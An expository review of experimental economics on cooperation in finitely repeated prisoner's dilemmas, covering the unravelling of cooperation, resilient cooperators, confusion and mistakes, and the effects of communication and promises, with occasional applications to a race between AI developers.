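The number of rounds clearly matters in these experiments. Embrey and colleagues' explanation is that a longer game makes cooperation worthwhile with less trust in the other player, as in the break-even calculation for a selfish player. Another common explanation is that people can't reason backward from the end of a long game.

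To measure this, they compare just two strategies, grim trigger and always defect. If the partner uses grim trigger with probability p and always defects otherwise, a grim-trigger player earns H with probability p and loses l with probability 1 − p. A player who always defects earns 1 + g with probability p and nothing otherwise. The two strategies are equally good when

pH − (1 − p)l = p(1 + g)

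Solving for p gives

p = l/((H − 1) + l − g)

This threshold is called the size of the basin of attraction of always defect, a term from the study of changing populations. If people gradually switch to whichever of the two strategies earns more, a population with a smaller share of grim-trigger players than this will end up always defecting. When the value is near 0, a little trust is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. When it is near 1, a player must be almost certain that the partner will cooperate too.

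For ten rounds with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 1, the break-even chance is 1/(9 + 1 − 1), or one in nine. It was slightly lower, one in ten, in the simple example of self-interested cooperation because that player planned to defect in the last round, whereas a grim-trigger player cooperates to the end.

Under the formula, the basin is smaller than 1 only if H − 1 is larger than g, so a very large gain from defecting must be offset by many rounds of play. If a round of mutual restraint in an AI race were worth 1 to a developer, and pushing ahead while its rival held back were worth 11, g would be 10. Even if the rival were certain to reciprocate, the developer would do better with grim trigger than by always defecting only if more than eleven rounds remained.

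In the earlier experiments, games with more rounds nearly always had a smaller basin, so it was hard to tell which mattered. Embrey and colleagues separated them in an experiment with 212 undergraduates at New York University. In every version, each player earned 51 points for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the difficult game, defecting on a cooperator earned 87 points and left the cooperator with 5. In the easy game, those payoffs were 63 and 22. Games lasted four or eight rounds, and the players knew which. Each person played a single version 20 or 30 times, with a new randomly assigned partner each game.

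The difficult payoffs give g = (87 − 39)/12 − 1 = 3 and l = 34/12, or about 2.83. The paper's text has g = 2.5, but this must be an error, since its tables use 3 and the design depends on that value. The easy payoffs give g = 1 and l = 17/12, or about 1.42. The four basins follow from these values, and the last two columns show the share of people who cooperated in round 1.

| Version | Basin of always defect | First game | Games 16 to 30 |
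|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 2.83/(3 + 2.83 − 3) = 1.00 | 48% | 20% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 2.83/(7 + 2.83 − 3) = 0.41 | 44% | 57% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 1.42/(3 + 1.42 − 1) = 0.41 | 45% | 45% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 1.42/(7 + 1.42 − 1) = 0.19 | 57% | 88% |

In the difficult four-round game, trusting a partner brings no gain on this measure. Even if the partner is certain to play grim trigger, cooperating throughout earns 4 × 51 = 204 points, the same as always defecting (87 + 3 × 39 = 204). First-round cooperation fell to about 20% in that game and rose to nearly 90% in the easy eight-round game.

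The measure exaggerates how hopeless the difficult four-round game is. A player who cooperates for three rounds and defects in the fourth earns 240 points against a grim-trigger partner, so that player would need only about a 49% chance of meeting one. Embrey and colleagues acknowledge that grim trigger is never the best reply. They use the basin as a simple summary of the balance between risk and reward, and it works well for that.

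The difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game have exactly the same basin (17/41), so if long games encouraged cooperation because people can't reason back through them, the eight-round game should have produced more of it. In the first 15 games, 49% cooperated in round 1 in both versions. In the last 15, 57% did so in the eight-round game and 45% in the four-round game, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only three sessions of each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and the 12-point gap is consistent with one. The earlier experiments also suggest that length affects cooperation mostly by changing the basin. In those experiments, each extra round raised first-round cooperation by about three percentage points, but by only one after Embrey and colleagues took the basin into account.

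In their first game, players cooperated in round 1 between 44% and 57% of the time in all four versions, even where cooperating made little sense. As they gained experience, the rates came to differ widely between versions. Developers are racing to build advanced AI for the first time, so the beginners' rates may be more relevant. But these rates may overstate how much developers would cooperate, since firms and governments have plenty of experience of other contests and can hire people to do the backward reasoning.

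### The first defection moves back

In the easy eight-round game, cooperation over all eight rounds rose from 48% in the first game to 61% in the eighth, then fell to 52% by the thirtieth. Researchers who stopped after the eighth game would have concluded that people learn to cooperate. First-round cooperation kept rising for most of the session, which by itself seems to count against the unravelling view.

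Over successive games, cooperation in round 8 trended downwards from the start. In round 7 it rose briefly and then fell, and in round 6 it rose further and for longer before declining. Among pairs that got past round 1 without a defection, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier with every ten games. Even if that pace held, it would take about 70 games to move from the last round to the first, more than twice as many as anybody played.

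Embrey and colleagues find the same pattern when they examine Andreoni and Miller's data in this way. Cooperation in the last round fell quickly. In each earlier round, cooperation rose until it had fallen far enough in the next round, then fell as well. Selten and Stoecker most likely saw a different stage of the same process than Andreoni and Miller did.

The evidence is less clear in the difficult eight-round game. Only 65% of play fitted a threshold strategy in the last game, compared with 89% in the easy eight-round game and 94% in both four-round games. The average round of first defection also rose slightly, from 2.8 in the first half of the session to 3.1 in the second. About a third of the play in this version had not converged to threshold strategies when the session ended, although Embrey and colleagues describe the convergence as universal. In their most cautious statistical test,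 the increase in threshold play is clear for the four versions together but misses the usual 5% significance level in each one alone.

Later work suggests that unravelling takes so long partly because players are slightly too optimistic about their partners. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) asked players what they expected their partner to do and found that the answers were generally accurate. But in a working-paper version, Aoyagi and colleagues report that players were slightly too optimistic late in games with a known end. The abstract of Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), an earlier version, adds that people tend to overestimate how many others use their own strategy and underestimate how many use less cooperative ones. Players who overestimate how long their partners will cooperate have less reason to defect sooner.

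### What might happen after a thousand games

No laboratory session is long enough to show whether unravelling ever finishes, so Embrey and colleagues simulated it. In their model, each person starts with beliefs about which strategies partners use, and after every game gives more weight to the strategy that best fits what the partner did. The person then chooses a strategy, usually one that should do well given those beliefs, and carries it out with occasional slips. Embrey and colleagues estimated separately for each of their subjects how quickly they learned and how often they slipped. Nothing in the model forces people to settle on threshold strategies or to defect sooner.

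They ran 100,000 simulated sessions for each version, each with 14 people drawn at random from those who had played that version. In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation can stay above 80% even after very long experience. Cooperation in the later rounds does unravel, falling by the thousandth game to 20% in round 4, 9% in round 5 and 1% in round 8. In the other three versions, cooperation quickly falls below 10%.

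The payoffs seem to explain most of the difference. When simulated people who learn like the players of the easy eight-round game face the difficult payoffs, cooperation drops below 10% in fewer than 50 games. Cooperation unravels only to a limited extent when those who learn like the players of the difficult game are given the easy payoffs.

The reason is that people in the easy game lose so little by cooperating a little too long that they have hardly any pressure to change. Their most profitable plan at the start of the session is to defect from round 7 or 8, and by the end it is to defect from round 5 or 6. In the difficult eight-round game, always defecting earns the most throughout the session.

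Cooperative people play a smaller part in these simulations. Embrey and colleagues left out the most cooperative fifth of the easy-game players, and then the most cooperative two fifths. Cooperation unravelled somewhat faster without them, but the effect was limited. This counts against the idea that a few committed cooperators sustain cooperation, at least if people behave as the model assumes.

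There are good reasons not to treat the simulations as a forecast. Embrey and colleagues estimated 15 numbers for each person in the eight-round games from at most 240 choices, all made in about an hour and a half. They then assumed that the person would go on learning in the same way for a thousand games. People who had cooperated in no more than two rounds of the session defect forever in the simulations, and simulated players can't invent new strategies. When a partner's moves fit both a threshold strategy and tit-for-tat, the model always counts them as the threshold strategy, which prevents tit-for-tat from reviving cooperation once everybody has settled on threshold strategies.

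The prediction for the difficult eight-round game is the least certain. Among real players, first-round cooperation rose from 44% in the first game to 58% in the thirtieth, so the simulated collapse requires a reversal that nobody observed. The collapse also depends on people eventually ceasing to make slips. If slips persist, simulated cooperation in the thousandth game is noticeably higher, though still below 30%, and 30 games are too few to tell whether slips persist.

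Even in the easy eight-round game, the simulations don't show whether cooperation would eventually disappear. It is still falling slowly after a thousand games, and Embrey and colleagues say they cannot rule out that it would settle above zero.

A long period of steady cooperation also wouldn't settle whether cooperation eventually unravels. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar simulated populations in which strategies spread according to how well they did. Cooperation eventually died out, but it could first last so long that the population seemed to have settled down. In games with favourable payoffs, then, cooperation may be collapsing very slowly, or a stable remnant may survive. To find out which, experimenters need people to play far more than 30 games, as they did in an experiment that lasted twenty weekdays.

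## The view that a persistent minority sustains cooperation

In August 2015, 94 people in the United States and Canada each played the ten-round game, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, about 375 times. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) report in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that cooperation unravelled for about a week and then largely stabilized. They attribute this to resilient cooperators, players who never make a habit of defecting first, even after many of their partners have defected first. On this view, most people can be as selfish as the theory assumes and still cooperate for most of the game, as long as enough others refuse to defect first.

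### Twenty days of play

Mao and colleagues recruited 113 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and split them at random into two groups. Each group played a daily session of 20 games, at the same hour, for 20 consecutive weekdays. Players got a new random partner from their group for every game and never learned who it was. They earned money in proportion to their points, averaging $4.47 per session of about 35 minutes, plus a $20 bonus if they completed at least 18 sessions. Mao and colleagues excluded anyone who missed more than two sessions, which left 94 players.

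On the first day, over 80% of players cooperated in round 1. Cooperation in rounds 9 and 10 fell during that day and for several days afterwards, much as in shorter experiments. The pattern of first defections changed significantly from day to day until day 7, after which the changes were too small to detect. Overall cooperation stayed above 84% throughout. With these payoffs, players therefore collected at least 84% of what they could have gained by always cooperating rather than always defecting.

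The daily averages make play look more stable than it was. Even late in the experiment, cooperation in the last two rounds fell slightly during each day and recovered overnight. Between the last game of one day and the first game of the next, it rose by about 17 percentage points in round 9 and 14 in round 10. The stable level therefore depended partly on players starting fresh each day. If they had played all 400 games without a break, cooperation might have settled lower or kept falling.

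### Who kept cooperating

Between 15% and 20% of games contained no defection, which requires two players who both refuse to defect first. If 40% of players refuse to, random pairing puts two of them together in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of games.

To identify individual resilient cooperators, Mao and colleagues compared each player's moves with eleven strategies: grim trigger and the ten threshold strategies that start defecting in rounds 1 to 10. One game is often not enough to tell these strategies apart, because a partner who defects early hides what the player had planned. So they found the strategy that best fitted each player's recent games, giving each game about 18% less weight than the one after it. They settled ties between grim trigger and a threshold strategy in favour of the threshold strategy, which made resilient cooperators harder to find. About 19% of play fitted none of the eleven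 strategies on the first day, but less than 1% did by day 7.

From day 7 on, 36 of the 94 players used grim trigger in at least 80% of their games. Most of the other 58 had started that way too, but later began to defect in round 10, then in round 9, and often earlier. Because so many players changed their strategy, a one-day experiment would have greatly overestimated the number of resilient cooperators. One player who had tried to cooperate until the end but gave up wrote that "it became evident that I was only being cheated over and over again".

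In a survey at the end, 38 players said they had resisted the temptation to defect first, even after seeing others behave selfishly. Of these, 33 were among the 36 whom Mao and colleagues had identified from their moves. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the 36 were just an artefact of the classification.

The resilient cooperators earned significantly less than the other players on every day after the first, but they probably didn't lose much money. If all the other players defected from round 9, a resilient cooperator would average 46.4 points a game and the others 47.6. At the rate the experiment paid, the difference comes to about 11 cents a day. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will put up with being exploited for weeks, but weak evidence that they would do so if it cost them a lot of money.

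### Why the unravelling stops

Mao and colleagues explain the result with a simulation of 100 players in which the resilient cooperators always play grim trigger. Each selfish player keeps count of the strategies that past partners have used, calculates what every possible reply would earn against that mix, and usually chooses one of the most profitable.

In simulations with no resilient cooperators, selfish players come to defect from round 1 within 400 games. With 40 resilient cooperators, play settles after 100 to 150 games, equivalent to five to eight days of the experiment. Most selfish players then defect from round 9, and many of the rest from round 8 or 10. This pattern stays stable for 4,000 games. From day 7 of the experiment onwards, selfish players first defected in about round 8.2 on average.

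The payoffs show why unravelling stops there. In this table, 40% of partners are resilient cooperators, and the rest start defecting in the round listed in the first column. The other columns give a selfish player's expected points.

| Other selfish players defect from | Defect in the same round | Defect one round earlier | Hold out until round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 10 | 49.6 | 50.0 | 49.6 |
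| Round 9 | 47.6 | 48.0 | 47.2 |
| Round 8 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Round 7 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 44.8 |
| Round 6 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

Defecting one round before the other selfish players always earns slightly more than defecting with them, so at first the selfish players defect earlier and earlier. But each time they move a round earlier, they also lose a round of cooperation with the resilient 40%. Once the others defect from round 7, a selfish player earns more by cooperating until round 10. The selfish players therefore keep changing when they defect within the last few rounds, and defection doesn't spread back to the first round.

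In the simulation, the critical share of resilient cooperators is about 10%, the same as the break-even chance for a selfish player in a ten-round game. Below that share, cooperation disappears completely, and above it, the selfish players defect later the more resilient cooperators there are. Once all the selfish players always defect, none of them has a reason to start cooperating again unless the share of resilient cooperators is above the critical share.

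The critical share should therefore depend on the payoffs and the number of rounds. The break-even formula gives these rough values for the experiments that tested unravelling:

| Experiment | Rounds | Critical share |
|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 10 | 10% |
| Selten and Stoecker | 10 | 12% |
| Embrey and colleagues, easy payoffs | 8 | 17% |
| Embrey and colleagues, difficult payoffs | 8 | 29% |
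| Embrey and colleagues, easy payoffs | 4 | 32% |
| Embrey and colleagues, difficult payoffs | 4 | 49% |

In a short game or one with harsh payoffs, even 40% might not be enough to sustain cooperation. Harsher payoffs would probably also make fewer people willing to be resilient cooperators. Mao and colleagues expect the number of resilient cooperators to depend on the gain, the loss and the length of the game, but they measured it for only one combination. They also left their prediction of a critical share for future experiments to test.

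Older experiments give some hints that such people exist elsewhere. Three of Selten and Stoecker's 35 students, or 9%, never planned to defect. That is slightly below the critical share for their payoffs, which fits with cooperation still unravelling when the experiment ended after 25 games. Mao and colleagues' players had passed 25 games early on the second day, so cooperation might still have stabilised with more games. Embrey and colleagues also describe a 1992 experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey on the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or let it continue. Backward induction predicts that the first player will end it at once. Most people learned to end the game earlier, but some never ended it despite many chances.

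### Doubts about the experiment

Cooperation in round 1 on the first day was much higher than the 40–60% that Mao and colleagues describe as usual. They point to payoffs that were unusually favourable to cooperation and to fairly long games, both of which tend to raise cooperation. They also note that players knew the experiment would last a month, which may have made them more patient with each other.

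The online recruits may also have been unusually cooperative. Mao and colleagues reply that earlier studies found people from Mechanical Turk cooperating about as much as people in laboratories, but acknowledge that the website's users may have changed since. The 19 people who dropped out don't seem to have biased the result. Only one had an unusual cooperation rate for the days played, and almost all said they had forgotten a session or couldn't attend. But people who will commit to a month of daily sessions may be more dependable than most.

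Another difficulty is that players could have guessed that they would meet the same people again. With fewer than 60 people in a group, each player must have met every other member about seven or eight times. Mao and colleagues accept that cooperation might not last among people who never expect to meet again. The repeated meetings probably mattered less than they seem to, because players couldn't recognise anyone and so couldn't reward or punish a particular person. Someone might still have cooperated to keep the whole group cooperative, but one person in a group of about 50 would have had very little influence on that.

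It's also unclear how the finding would apply to a race among a few AI developers. The simulated selfish players cooperate because they regularly meet resilient cooperators among many changing partners. An AI developer keeps facing the same few rivals, so whether those rivals are resilient cooperators matters much more than how common such people are in general. Two rivals drawn at random from Mao and colleagues' players would both be resilient cooperators only about 15% of the time.

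### The conflict with the other simulations

When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative two fifths of players from their simulations of the easy eight-round game, cooperation unravelled only somewhat faster. But when Mao and colleagues replaced the resilient two fifths with selfish players in their simulation, cooperation disappeared altogether.

Part of the conflict comes from how Embrey and colleagues chose whom to remove. They had each simulated person play 300 games against a partner who always defects, and ranked people by how often they still cooperated in the last 50 or so. This picks out people who learn slowly or often make mistakes. A resilient cooperator stops cooperating as soon as the partner defects, and so may rank quite low. Embrey and colleagues may therefore have failed to remove many of the most important players.

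Each simulation depends on an assumption that the other does not make. Mao and colleagues' resilient cooperators cannot change, so cooperation must survive if there are enough of them. Embrey and colleagues assume that everybody keeps learning as they did during the first 20 or 30 games. But in the four-week experiment, many people who still looked like resilient cooperators at that stage later began to defect first. The four weeks of real play are better evidence on whether some people keep cooperating, though they covered only one mild set of payoffs.

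Another explanation, from Embrey and colleagues, also fits these people. They may cooperate for longer than is profitable because it costs them so little. A loss of about 11 cents a day is at least as consistent with that explanation as with a firm principle. If this explanation is right, many resilient cooperators would start defecting first under harsher payoffs.

An experiment that varied the share of resilient cooperators directly could settle most of this. Experimenters would first have people play for two weeks to identify the resilient cooperators. They would then form new groups in which 0%, 5%, 20% or 40% of players were resilient, and have them play for several more weeks. If Mao and colleagues are right, cooperation should disappear in the groups with 0% or 5% and stabilise in the others. If it declined at the same speed in all the groups, the payoffs would be a better explanation.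 Repeating the experiment with harsher payoffs would show how many people remain resilient when they lose more by cooperating.

Computer players could also stand in for the resilient cooperators, as the tit-for-tat program did in Andreoni and Miller's experiment. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) similarly placed artificial players among the human ones in a public goods game. These players either always contributed everything or always contributed nothing.

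### Why they hold out

Resilient cooperators gave four kinds of reason in the final survey. Some cared about the other player, and one wrote "I tried to get the best outcome for me and the other person". Others wanted to be fair, or had felt guilty after defecting first. A third group thought cooperating was in their own interest in such a long experiment. The rest seem to have cooperated out of habit and gave no further reason. Mao and colleagues don't say which mattered most, because they didn't design the experiment to separate the motives.

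The players' moves count against simple altruism. With these payoffs, someone who valued a partner's points more than half as much as their own would keep cooperating even after the partner defected. Resilient cooperators stop cooperating then, so if they care about their partners, that care must depend on how the partners treat them. A sense of fairness fits this behaviour better.

Self-interest is also a poor explanation, at least if the players understood their situation, because those who defected near the end earned more. Some cooperators may have believed that defecting would teach others to defect earlier, but in a group of that size they were probably wrong. Many people who seem to cooperate on principle may therefore have misjudged which choice would earn them more.

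### Cooperation by mistake

One way to test for mistakes is to have people play against a computer that follows a known rule, so that no other person benefits from their cooperation and they don't have to guess what the other player will do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer that used grim trigger. They explained the rule, made people pass a quiz on it, and showed them the computer's next move before each choice.

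Everyone played 24 games with payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15. After each round there was a fixed and known chance, δ, of another. Always cooperating earns 75/(1 − δ) on average, and always defecting earns 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). These are equal when δ is 0.5, so the most profitable plan is to cooperate in every round if δ is higher than that and to defect in every round if it is lower. Duffy and colleagues tested three groups:

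| | Students, online | Mechanical Turk | Students in a laboratory, longer games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 100 | 149 | 101 |
| Always made the most profitable choice | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Cooperated in round 1 when δ was 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| Cooperated at least once after defecting | 52% | 54% | 60% |

Cooperating with the computer when δ, the chance of another round, is only 0.1 loses money on average and helps nobody. Cooperating after having defected is a mistake at any δ, because the computer will never cooperate again in that game. People from Mechanical Turk cooperated much more than students when δ was 0.1. Mao and colleagues also recruited from Mechanical Turk, so some of the high cooperation in their experiment may have been error.

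The figures of 1–3% understate people's competence, because a single mistake in 48 choices, or 99 in the longer games, disqualified someone. But people made the most profitable choice only about 60% of the time, not much better than chance. They cooperated much more often when δ was high, so they understood the incentives at least roughly.

Mistakes can also reduce cooperation. In the longer games, the most profitable plan was to cooperate in 88 of the 99 choices, but people defected far too often. About 86% of them could have earned more by cooperating every time. People with higher scores on a short test of careful reasoning earned more and made fewer mistakes, but in the first two groups they were no more or less likely to cooperate.

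As they gained experience, people in the first two groups more often cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently because they were trying to guess the last round. These players had no reason to fear that their partner would defect first, so some of the late defection in games between people may also come from trying to guess the last round. These games ended at random, but when the last round is known, the best plan against grim trigger is to cooperate until that round and then defect. Many of Mao and colleagues' selfish players learned to do something close to this.

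The argument that cooperation is often a mistake began with public goods games. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divided into the same types whether they played with computers or with other people. Some matched what the others contributed, and some gave nothing. People who misunderstood how to earn the most tended to cooperate more.

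That experiment had only 72 participants, but *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022) repeated the comparison with 845. Each person in a group of four had 20 units of money, and every unit put into the pot returned 0.4 units to each member, so a participant always earned the most by keeping everything. Participants stated how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the other members, once when those members were people and once when they were computers that contributed at random. 76% of participants gave more when other people gave more, and 69% gave more when the computers gave more. Only 7% gave more when other people gave more but gave nothing when grouped with computers.

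Burton-Chellew and colleagues think that many participants mistake the game for a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each player does best by doing whatever the other does. Someone who makes this mistake will match other people's contributions purely to earn more. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) also argue that contributions fall over time mainly because confused players learn what pays, and less because disappointed cooperators retaliate.

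Other researchers dispute how much confusion there is. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, made people answer a quiz correctly before playing and found that no more than 4% misunderstood the game. They think people contribute because they care about others or, when playing with computers, because they follow social norms. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that 74% of the people in Wang's second study still failed a question Burton-Chellew's team had used in 2016, which asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with a less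 thorough quiz, and that people still contributed a lot when playing with computers.

Better evidence against confusion comes from *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, in which some participants were told which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group. This had no statistically significant effect on what they contributed. Games against computers may also be an imperfect test, because people may treat computers as if they were human. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, people cooperated about as much with a computer as with a person in a prisoner's dilemma, but defected more when a roulette wheel made the other player's choices. Those participants were not told how the computer would play, though, so this explanation applies less well to the people whom Duffy and colleagues told exactly what their computer would do.

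Error probably explains much of the cooperation among beginners, but it explains the resilient cooperators less convincingly. They had played hundreds of games and seen many partners gain by defecting first, and most of them said they had been tempted to defect but resisted. Whether they cooperated on principle or by mistake matters for an AI race, because a developer's analysts would probably notice a mistake and correct it. An experimenter could test this by having resilient cooperators play ten rounds against a computer they know uses grim trigger. Those who cooperate for their partner's sake should defect in round 10, because there would be no partner to hurt, while those who cooperate from habit or by mistake should cooperate in every round.

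## What communication adds when nothing enforces a promise

Most players in these experiments could show their intentions only through their moves, so a resilient cooperator could not tell a new partner that cooperating was safe. Standard theory predicts that letting people talk will make no difference in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff and nothing enforces it. With payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating, whatever the players have promised. A player who plans to defect still wants the partner to cooperate, because that is worth 4 points. Honest and dishonest players therefore have the same reason to promise cooperation, so the partner learns nothing from the promise. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2011) point out in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social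 dilemmas* that promises to cooperate should not be credible in repeated games with a known last round either. On this reasoning, a selfish AI developer would ignore a rival's unenforced promise to hold back.

### How much talking helps

The experiments contradict this prediction. Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) reviewed 35 years of published experiments and concluded that pure self-interest usually does not fit the results. Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 measurements of communication's effect on cooperation and found an average effect size of d = 1.01.

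The statistic d is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the typical spread of individual results. If those results follow a bell curve, a d of 1.01 means the average person who could talk was more cooperative than about 84% of those who couldn't. A standard conversion turns d into a change in the share of people who choose one of two options. The last column assumes the two shares lie equally far above and below 50%.

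| Form of communication | d | Equivalent rise in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| All forms | 1.01 | From 29% to 71% |
| Face-to-face discussion | 1.21 | From 25% to 75% |
| Written messages | 0.46 | From 40% to 60% |

*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) draws on both reviews and puts the average gain from meeting and talking at 40 percentage points, which agrees well with the first row. Balliet also found a stronger effect in larger groups, and no significant difference between talking before a repeated game and talking during it.

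Jin, Spadaro and Balliet compared communication with other changes to the rules of a social dilemma in a newer meta-analysis, *Institutions and Cooperation*. They found that communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments) raised cooperation the most.

Part of the advantage of face-to-face discussion seems to come from seeing the other person. Agranov's review *Communication in Games* describes a 2001 public goods experiment by Brosig and others in which talking by video worked as well as meeting in person, but talking by audio alone worked significantly worse.

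### Why people cooperate after talking

A promise can change behaviour if some people dislike breaking their word. With payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, defecting earns 2 points more whatever the partner does, so someone who would give up more than 2 points to avoid breaking a promise will cooperate after making one. That person also has a reason to promise, because a promise may persuade the partner to cooperate. Talking may help people guess whether a partner will cooperate, which matters to anyone who wants to cooperate only if the partner does. Or it may make two strangers feel that they belong together.

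To separate these explanations, He and colleagues had 334 people in Amsterdam play a single round with payoffs of 12, 8, 4 and 0. On the common scale, this is the same game as the one with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 1. Everyone met their partner at some point, so the prospect of an awkward meeting was the same in every version of the experiment.

| Contact before the choice | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
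| None | 21% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | Slightly more than 21% |
| Two minutes of talk without promises | 43% |
| Two minutes of unrestricted talk | 77% |

In the third version, people could talk but could not say anything that their later choice to cooperate or defect might turn into a lie. This kind of talk roughly doubled cooperation, and allowing promises added another 34 percentage points. Most people who promised to cooperate did so.

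A promise commits the speaker and helps the listener predict what the speaker will do. He and colleagues used participants' expectations of each other to separate these two effects. They attribute about 74% of the total effect to better guesses about the partner and 26% to commitment, or about 41 and 15 of the 56 points that unrestricted talk added. They found no evidence that reduced social distance played a part.

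Better guesses about what a partner will do can't be the whole explanation. The experiment by He and colleagues also classed participants as selfish or social, based on how they divided money with another person in a separate test. The selfish people cooperated much less than the social ones when they had no contact beforehand, but the gap was much smaller or absent in the other versions. A selfish player would defect even when sure the partner would cooperate, so either something besides information influenced these people or the test misclassified them.

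Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024), in *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?*, directly measured players' guesses about whether their partner would cooperate. Their 144 participants in Potsdam played one round without talking and then one with a new partner after a five-minute written chat. Cooperation rose from 44% to 64%. The share who thought their partner would probably cooperate was 56% without communication, 76% when they knew a chat was coming, and 86% after it. Participants also became more certain of their guesses.

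But chatting made participants too confident in their partners. Afterward, they put the chance that their partner had cooperated at 79% on average, while only 64% of people did. A dishonest partner could exploit that overconfidence.

Several studies have found that promises predict behaviour well. Those listed by He and colleagues include two studies of television game shows (Belot and others, 2010; van den Assem and others, 2012), which are valuable because contestants play for much more money than people in a laboratory. But a promise can predict cooperation without causing it, if people who already mean to cooperate are more willing to promise.

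An experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg, which Agranov describes, suggests that the words of a promise have little effect on their own. In the game they studied, one player decides whether to trust another. Messages that the second player wrote freely helped win the first player's trust, but a ready-made message containing the words "I promise" did not. Anyone could send the ready-made message, so it revealed little about the sender.

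The evidence for group feeling is weaker. Ten seconds of silence is a poor test of it, and two minutes of friendly conversation could create some fellow feeling even without promises. But He and colleagues report that when other experimenters let people talk about subjects unrelated to the game, it had little effect on cooperation. Cooperation therefore seems to depend more on what people say about the game than on whether they have talked.

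### Talking when there are many rounds

Talk can produce almost universal cooperation at the start of a repeated game, even when players know which round is last. In *Cooperation through communication* (Kagel 2018), opponents could talk freely in such games, and 95% to 100% of them cooperated in round 1, whether they played as individuals or in teams of two. Without talk, players in Embrey and colleagues' easy eight-round game came close to 90% cooperation only after many games.

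Kagel's players talked mainly about how much more they could earn by cooperating, and said very little about punishment. If one player defected early, the pair usually had to compensate the other before they could cooperate again.

A high cooperation rate in round 1 doesn't show that talk prevents unravelling, which begins in the last rounds. Agranov cites a 2006 ten-round public goods experiment by Bochet and others, in which contributions declined only mildly among groups that could talk freely. The decline may have happened only because the game was ending. However, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*, point out that those groups played only one ten-round game, so nobody knows whether their cooperation would have lasted as they gained experience. Selten and Stoecker's students began planning to defect earlier and earlier only after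 about a dozen games. An experiment like the one by Mao and colleagues, with a chat added before each game, would be a much better test.

In theory, communication can help more when the game has no known end. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium, but so can constant defection, and players need some way to settle on the better one. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found that a chat before the game was enough to produce high and stable cooperation if players could see each other's moves. In the working-paper version, Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) report that the chat raised cooperation by 53 percentage points over the whole session and by 66 in the last three games. Players also became more forgiving and more willing to overlook a defection.

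### When messages fail

In many experiments, players can communicate only by announcing the move they intend to make. Agranov's review finds that such announcements have little or no effect in prisoner's dilemmas. They work well in a trust dilemma, where a player who says "I will cooperate" and is believed does best by keeping their word.

Repetition can give players a reason to keep their word, and Arechar and colleagues tested how much this matters. Their 312 participants in Nottingham played games with a seven in eight chance of another round after each one. The computer reversed each player's move one time in eight, and the partner saw only the result. In some versions, players also sent the message "I chose A" or "I chose B", so an honest player could explain that a defection had been an accident.

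A player who cooperated always gave up 2 points. The partner gained 4 points in the high-return game, as with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, and 3 points in the low-return game. On the common scale, g and l were both 1 in the high-return game and both 2 in the low-return game.

| Game | Cooperation in round 1, without → with messages | Cooperation in all rounds, without → with messages |
|---|---|---|
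| High return | 47% → 60% | 33% → 44% |
| Low return | 39% → 28% | 25% → 21% |

In the high-return game, players could sustain cooperation in their own interest by punishing defections, even though they sometimes punished accidents. In the low-return game, simple strategies of this kind didn't work, and people lied more often. Arechar and colleagues tentatively suggest that "I meant to cooperate" wasn't credible there and that the messages may have made players more suspicious of each other. They describe the effect of communication in that game as negative "if anything".

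Their conclusion that cheap talk helps only when people already have a selfish reason to cooperate is too broad. In the single-round experiment by He and colleagues, participants had no such reason, yet unrestricted talk more than tripled cooperation. The conclusion fits one-line messages much better than conversation.

Even a selfish reason to cooperate is not always enough. Camera and colleagues put 180 students at Purdue University into groups of four, who played each other in changing pairs. The payoffs were 30, 25, 10 and 5, so g and l were each only a third, and every round had a 95% chance of being followed by another. Players could see how often people in their group had cooperated, but not who had done so. They could sustain full cooperation by threatening to defect on the whole group.

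In two versions, players made public statements about what they and others should do, choosing from "Y" for cooperate, "Z" for defect and "not sure". These statements did not raise cooperation. Most people took cooperative statements as sincere and cooperated more when they saw more of them. That made lying more profitable, and because the statements were anonymous, lying did not harm a player's reputation. Some players announced cooperation and then defected.

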